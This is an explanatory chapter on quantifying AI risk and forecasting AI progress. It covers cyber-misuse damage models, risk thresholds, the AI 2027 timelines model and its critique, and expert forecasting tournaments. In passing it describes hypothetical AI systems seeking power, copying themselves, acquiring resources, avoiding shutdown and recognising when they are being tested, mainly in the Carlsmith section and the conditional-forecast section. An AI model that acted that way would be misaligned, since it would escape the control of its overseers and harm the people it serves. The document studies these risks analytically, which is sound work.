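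|---|---|---|
| Median | $10 million | $10 million |
| 90% interval | $1 million to $100 million | $100,000 to $1 billion |
| Span | 100 | 10,000 |
| Mean | $27 million | $500 million |

The mean exceeds the median because damage can be far above the median but cannot be less than zero. For a lognormal, the ratio of mean to median is e^(σ²/2), which is about 2.7 for the independent case and about 50 for the other case. The worst 5% of draws contribute about 40% of the mean even when the factors are independent. Two people may therefore report different figures from the same model, if one gives the median (about $10 million) and the other the mean (about $27 million).

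Real factors are probably between the two columns. A profitable type of attack attracts more criminals, who also try more often, which widens the range. Heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences, which lowers the success rate and narrows the range. Researchers rarely have data on how strong these links are, although the links change the mean almost twentyfold in this example.

### Finding the input that matters

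A sensitivity analysis tests how far a result moves when its assumptions change. In the example with independent factors, each one contributes a quarter of the variance, so learning the exact number of attackers would only narrow the total's range from a factor of 100 to about 54. If the damage per success is more uncertain than the rest, with a range spanning a factor of 100, the total spans a factor of about 440. Learning the number of attackers would reduce this to about 280, while learning the damage would reduce it to about 54, so researchers with money for one more study should spend it on damage.

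The factor that contributes most to a result's uncertainty may not be the one that contributes most to its increase. If AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the success rate by 2 and damage by 1.1, total damage roughly quadruples. Because the factors multiply, analysts use logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the increase, and the success rate accounts for half (ln 2 / ln 3.96 ≈ 0.50). A company would use this figure when deciding where to add defences.

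### From benchmark scores to damage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built the most detailed public models of this type. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It uses the four factors above, but splits the success rate into the stages of an attack. An attacker has to get through every stage, and the probability of each depends on success at the one before. Small improvements across the stages therefore compound. If an attack has five stages, raising the probability of each from 40% to 50% raises the attack's chance of success from about 1% to about 3%.

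They first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using police, industry and press data. To connect the factors to something measurable, they then chose two benchmarks of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. No data link scores on these benchmarks to real attacks, so they relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgements from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from SaferAI, explains that the first risk models for AI must depend heavily on expert elicitation because many of the risks have no historical precedent.

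Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated each factor on the assumption that attackers had an AI system able to solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty. Every estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop, and each privately gave a second set of estimates. With ten factors and five tasks for each benchmark, one scenario required 50 estimates per expert in each round.

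This took so long that the human experts covered only one scenario, extortion of small businesses. For the others, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers combined everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, with a probability distribution for each. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also propose using Bayesian networks to set limits on risk.

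In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI. An AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised it further. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

Estimates varied widely. On the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times the simulated increase. The human experts' distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own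 uncertainty. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce risk show how a model can produce misleading results. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline. A narrower range lowers the mean even if the median stays the same. In the worked example, shrinking the span from 100 to 10 would roughly halve expected damage, even if no one believed that attackers had become less effective.

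Another odd result is that current AI increased risk most for amateur phishing. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the scores can hardly justify that estimate. It probably reflects what the language model had already learned about phishing. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had broader worries about using benchmarks as inputs, including that models recognise when they are being tested and that developers report results in ways that can't be compared. Incident records don't solve these problems, because the usual databases of software vulnerabilities rarely record whether AI was involved.

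Simulated experts may improve. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of them on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and their estimates correlated with the true results at 0.87 to 0.95. In one comparison, their estimates differed from a human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark results, but it doesn't show that they can predict damage. The gap between the human panels is more worrying, because if one panel gave each of five stages a 40% chance of success and another gave each 56.6%, their estimates of overall success would differ almost sixfold.

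Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree with each other. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents in 1975. Critics attacked the figures, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such faults the same year. The precedent is only partly encouraging for AI, because nuclear engineers could observe how often valves and pumps fail, whereas most inputs to AI risk models are opinions.

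### Asking experts for the total

Researchers can also skip the steps and ask experts directly about the outcome. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the AI governance research centre GovAI surveyed experts on how much damage self-spreading malicious software would cause in 2026, with and without a particular AI capability being widely available. With the capability, their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high, and median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a similar approach on a much larger scale, with 272 experts estimating how likely each level of harm was over five years.

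The narrow questions in SaferAI's approach are easier to answer, and the answers show which step affects the total most. Two experts asked only for the total could both say "$50 million" while thinking of entirely different attacks. But experts can agree on every step and still reject the total if they think the model leaves out something important. For example, SaferAI's models hold defences fixed and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that AI also helps defenders, and that its net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. Experts can allow for this only if they are asked for the total.

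The same experts could answer both types of question. If their direct estimates of the total were far from the model's, the researchers would have reason to look for a missing factor or link. This check would add only a few questions to a process that already takes weeks.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest level of risk that a company or regulator will accept, such as a yearly probability of a given harm. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safety measures once a model has it. Most AI companies' safety policies use capability thresholds.

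In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, researchers at GovAI advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the worked example, a regulator will accept expected damage of up to $50 million a year. Expected damage without AI is $27 million, so AI could multiply it by about 1.9 before reaching the limit. Experts then estimate how capable an AI system would need to be to have that effect, and developers test their models for that level of capability.

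The GovAI researchers' reason was that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. The example supports them, because if the four factors are fully correlated, expected damage is $500 million before AI adds anything, which is already ten times the limit. A decision based directly on the risk estimate would depend on an assumption about correlation that nobody has checked. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model crosses them. Current risk estimates would often not meet this standard, because human and simulated experts' estimates can differ tenfold.

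Capability thresholds are subject to the same uncertainty, because someone had to estimate which capability corresponds to the acceptable risk. They also don't show how much protection is enough. Murray and colleagues point out that a company that never estimates risk can't know how far its safeguards reduce it. The best argument for GovAI's division of labour is that the disputed estimate is used only once, when the threshold is set, and outsiders can debate it then rather than during the rush to release a model. If risk estimates became more reliable, they could reasonably be used more directly in decisions.

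The choice of which harm to measure matters as much as the size of the threshold. In its study of cybercrime costs, GovAI observes that companies' safety policies usually focus on single large attacks, whereas cybercrime causes damage through many separate ones. If 20,000 attacks cost $500,000 each, they would cost $10 billion in total without triggering a threshold of $1 billion per attack.

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of risk. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that advises governments to make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm spreads. Backups of hospital records, for instance, are useful whether expected damage is $27 million or $500 million. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on resilience, and for that it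 needs at least a rough estimate of the risk.

### Carlsmith's six steps

One of the best-known decompositions of AI risk had almost no measured inputs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways their designers didn't intend. Each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

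| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
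| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith held the numbers lightly, with a range from 0.1% to 40%, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%. The table is now mostly of historical interest. Companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so many readers would put the first two steps close to 100%, which alone would raise the product to about 10%. (Whether probabilities for unprecedented events are useful at all is a separate dispute.)

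Critics objected that multiplying the probabilities of many stages biases the answer downwards, an error that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. If six steps should each get 95%, the combined probability is 74%, but a cautious estimator who gives each one 80% gets 26%. People also forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. In a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that companies deploy dangerous systems and that safeguards fail, and both facts should raise the probability of the next step. Finally, a catastrophe could happen by a route that isn't on the list, for example if someone built such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

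Carlsmith replied that leaving an argument whole can hide how many things have to go wrong for its conclusion to be true. He had also restated the argument with fewer steps, and doubted that routes outside the list made up more than about half of the risk. That concedes a lot, because routes making up half of the risk would double the total. Other defenders noted that good forecasters often split up questions, since people tend to overestimate how likely one dramatic event is to lead to another. Estimates can also be biased upward when someone lists many routes to a disaster and finds each "not too improbable", which can easily make the total too high.

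The objection describes mistakes that an estimator can look for, but it doesn't show that any particular product is too low. To check for bias, an estimator can also estimate the probability that the catastrophe does not happen, using a separate list of ways to avoid it. If the two probabilities add up to much less than 100%, the splitting has probably biased at least one of them downwards. The same check would be useful for SaferAI's models, which also multiply probabilities across a long series of stages and treat every stage as necessary.

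### Simulating policies

A risk model can compare policies if researchers estimate how each policy changes the inputs. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used stories instead. They started with short fictional accounts of harm from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. A language model rewrote each story as if a set of policies were in force. A second model, adjusted to match human ratings, scored the severity and reach of the harm in both versions. The researchers treated the fall in these scores as the policies' benefit.

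The score for a set of policies was

score = α × fall in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

Members of the public had suggested the policies and rated their support for them, and the researchers estimated the costs. The 31 policies on political manipulation can be combined in over two billion ways, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best sets found so far, makes small random changes and keeps the improvements.

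The results depended heavily on the weights:

| What counted | Average number of policies chosen | Fall in severity (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

On these figures, eight extra policies reduce severity by only another 0.09 points. But the very short lists are partly a result of the formula, which adds up the costs of all the policies and averages their public support. Each extra policy raises the total cost, but it raises average support only if it is more popular than the average of the others. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the runs selected at least one policy that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible.

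The simulation can show which policies remain in the final set when the weights change. For example, requiring technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data appeared in 69% of the final sets for political manipulation. A legislature could use a list of such policies to decide what to study next, and each run would cost $60 to $180.

This method cannot show that a policy works. Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and the people who gave the original ratings hardly agreed with one another (reliability was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the rewritten stories, the policy is also assumed to be in force and to do some good. New York's law on hiring software would probably look effective in such a story, although investigators found very few of the audits it requires.

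### Ratings in words

AI companies mostly rate the risk from their own models in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act on goals their developers didn't intend, as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic's rating was "low". The risk has probably risen, but readers can't tell from these ratings whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

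Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is in effect a risk model that uses words instead of numbers. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Unless such words have fixed numerical meanings, readers will calculate different risks from them. Someone who takes them to mean 1% and 70% gets a 0.3% chance of unmitigated harm, while someone who takes them to mean 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, 15 times as much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

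METR, the evaluator that developed the time-horizon measure, has reviewed several of these ratings. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI automating research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

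Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) separately reviewed the misalignment rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

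A rating of "low" risk can describe two different situations. Suppose the risk is the product of the probabilities that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and that nobody stops it. One analyst, who trusts the alignment training, puts these at 3%, 30% and 30%. Another, who trusts only the limits on capability, puts them at 30%, 3% and 30%. Both get 0.27% and could rate the risk as low. If a later model is capable enough to raise the second probability to 90%, the first analyst's estimate rises to 0.8% and the second's to 8%.

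## Forecasting AI progress and its effects

A forecast is easier to check if it gives the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a certain date. If it gives only a rating such as "low", nobody can show afterwards that it was off by a factor of three. AI forecasters use two main methods. In trend modelling, they fit a curve to past data and extend it. In judgemental forecasting, they ask people for probabilities and combine the answers. The methods overlap because someone has to use judgement to choose the curve, and sensible forecasters look at the trend before giving a probability.

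### Scoring and calibration

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once people know the outcome. The two most common are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better on both measures. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

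In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked people when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) had given to this outcome. Their scores would be:

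| | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 | −ln 0.023 ≈ 3.8 |
| Experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 | −ln 0.086 ≈ 2.5 |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have done slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.001 against the other group's 0.007.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose you think an event has probability q and report p. Your expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. A rule that scored forecasts by the distance between p and the outcome would not be proper, because if you thought an event 30% likely, you would do best by reporting 0%.

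The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most on very unlikely events. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The logarithmic rule is therefore better when the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, as it does for disasters.

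A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance occur. Calibration alone is of little use. About 20% of American state bills pass, so a forecaster who gives every bill a 20% chance is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Another forecaster might give a quarter of the bills a 65% chance and the rest 5%. If that forecaster is also calibrated, the score improves to 0.09, and the forecasts are much more useful to a lobbyist.

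Checking calibration requires many forecasts. If 20 independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 12% chance that none happens and a 13% chance that four or more do. A handful of hits or misses is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group released it with a model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

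The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. The main forecasters differed on the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. The model assigns 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The remaining 10% is for slowing growth.

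If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the total can never exceed 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings, at 2,000 working hours a year, and the time this takes depends heavily on how much each doubling shrinks:

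| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

These dates leave out the model's assumption that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast and would make it several times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. This speedup makes every date earlier and makes even the "exponential" curve superexponential.

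### Checking the model

The AI Futures Project had published its code and offered to pay people who found mistakes. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym took up the offer. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected first to the 10%. It was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet the forecasters had given it no range of uncertainty and little justification. (The caption of their public graph even gave it as 15%.)

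A Reddit user had shown that the curve was odd by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. On the formula above, with a 10% reduction, this adds 36 doublings but delays the ten-year horizon by only eight months. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 16 years for its first doubling. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10% reduction.

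titotal then drew six curves that could all be said to fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal thought a model with nine or more parameters was far too complicated for them. The reply agreed about the many curves and said the passage would have been at home on the group's own blog.

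Backtesting, which means running a model on the past and comparing the result with what happened, revealed the most concrete mistake. titotal ran the research speed-up backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had made progress only 3–30% faster. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the speed-up between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Fixing it made the median forecast date nine months later. After the fix, the superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better and the exponential one fitted them worse. The AI Futures Project called the good fit lucky, since nobody had backtested the model before publishing it.

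Reading the code also showed that the write-up was misleading. The model's more complex version supposedly began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but the simulation never used it. Instead, it used dates they had entered themselves, "informed" by the curve. Their assumption that scores could rise to 2.0 held up better than a curve fitted without a preset upper limit, which levelled off at about 0.5. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13.

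Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, prompted corrections, and the group added a few of its own. Together, these moved the simpler version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

They defended superexponential growth and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI ever exists, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point. But the argument doesn't show when that would start or how much faster growth would be. Lifland estimated from his own coding experience how much harder longer tasks are, and his answers implied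 that each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before over one range of task lengths and 30% less over another.

The published code let readers test such disagreements. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger describes rerunning the simulation with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero. In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that even with that setting the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

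### How the forecast and the critique have held up

By May 2026, 13 months after AI 2027 was published, METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months implied an 80% horizon of about 55 minutes. The AI 2027 model's exponential curve implied about 1 hour 50 minutes and its superexponential curve about 2 hours 20 minutes, both before counting any research speed-up. On 20 April the record was 1.5 hours, below both of the model's curves. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, above both. METR's long-run trend was clearly too slow, but a single new model changed whether the AI 2027 curves looked too fast or too slow.

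In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the whole scenario with events. In February 2026 they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on a benchmark of software repairs in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. They were grading their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

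The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group had circulated in 2025. That graph did not come from the model, as titotal had pointed out. Anyone who used the graph to check the forecast would have wrongly concluded that the horizon was well behind schedule.

titotal's critique was largely right about the model, however fast AI improves. It doesn't help much in predicting AI progress, because titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, and nobody can score a critique that contains no probabilities. The forecast has done better than the quality of the model gave reason to expect. If a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, the original 55% will get a Brier score of 0.20 and the corrected 30% will get 0.49, where lower is better. Fixing the bugs was still right, because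 a model with a known error can be more accurate than the corrected one only by luck.

titotal's practical advice was to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed, but added that such plans have to work if AI advances very quickly, too. On the evidence since, that addition looks right.

### Revised dates and the November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have often revised their dates. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2070. It was 2027 by the end of 2022, 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and the end of 2030 in January 2026. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says newspapers exaggerated the last delay by comparing an old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%). When a distribution has a long tail of late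 dates, the median falls after the mode, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself, because forecasts should change with new evidence. A fair scorer would record each probability with its date and grade every one.

The next revisions moved the forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly different milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest form of the second method, Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20 times, and assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every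 five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a date of May 2028.

The calculation is easy to repeat with different inputs. If the current speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, it gives spring 2030. The three forecasters' final medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

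Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic changed their minds. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives METR's central estimate that capability scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, which matches attributing 80% of METR's 0.9 increase to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

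They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among the simulations in their existing model that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

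Discarding simulations in this way is sound if the model is right and something unlikely happened. But a 4% result also suggests that the model may be wrong, in which case the few surviving simulations may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error and reached no firm conclusion. The agreement among their methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on data about one company. The 1.7 figure is very sensitive to METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If AI accounts for half, the figure is 1.45. There is good evidence that progress has sped up, but much less for a particular month in 2027. The claim is specific enough to score in about a year.

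### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest exercise in judgemental forecasting of catastrophes, which ran from June to October 2022. Over four stages of deliberation, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward matters because a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded.

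Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, published an interview with FRI's research director that gives the main estimates:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |

The groups differ sixfold on extinction but only about twofold on the lesser catastrophe. Karger warned that researchers don't know how to elicit very small probabilities well, so both extinction figures could be far too high or too low.

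FRI had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy over those three years had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, including the risk of extinction.

On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress:

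| Result that AI reached | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the same surge in language models produced all of these results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The participants expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines did, so the participants were not simply too cautious about technology.

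Individual forecasters of both types were less accurate than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a policymaker who gets an expert's forecast should ask how it compares with a simple extrapolation of the trend.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still did not beat the trend. Combining forecasts helps partly because of arithmetic. Suppose three people give an event 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.31, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as expecting AI to improve slowly.

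### Conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) next brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. FRI reports that the "concerned" group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "sceptical" group put it at 0.12%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question, and the two groups barely moved towards each other.

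They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. This takes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one thing if another happens. The two are linked by

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | event) × P(event) + P(catastrophe | no event) × P(no event)

One such event was a finding by a body like METR that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening. Under the formula, their estimate would fall only to 0.09% if it didn't happen. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, even though a "yes" would have changed their estimate a lot. The best question found was expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

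Much of the dispute between the concerned group and the sceptics was about timing. Rodriguez and Harris record surprisingly similar forecasts from the two groups for the next 1,000 years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, including extinction or the loss of half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30%.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. It also doesn't measure the causal effect of that condition. The concerned group would become more worried if two great powers went to war, partly because war might speed up AI development and partly because it would suggest the world is less stable than they had thought. Only the first is a reason to think that preventing the war would reduce the risk from AI.

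### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month, so researchers can track their forecasts as AI changes, which a tournament held in a single year does not allow. LEAP began in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Because that date is conditional, the unconditional chance by 2050 is 40% (80% × 50%), not 50%. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

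The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5 hours. The Mythos result of 3.1 hours came out while the survey was still open, so AI had already made most of the progress expected for the year with more than seven months left.

In an earlier wave of LEAP, *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median estimate of 60% by 2040. The forecast's score will depend partly on what counts as substantial help.

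Experts' average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose only slightly between the first and eighth waves, from 7.9 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.5 to 7.9.

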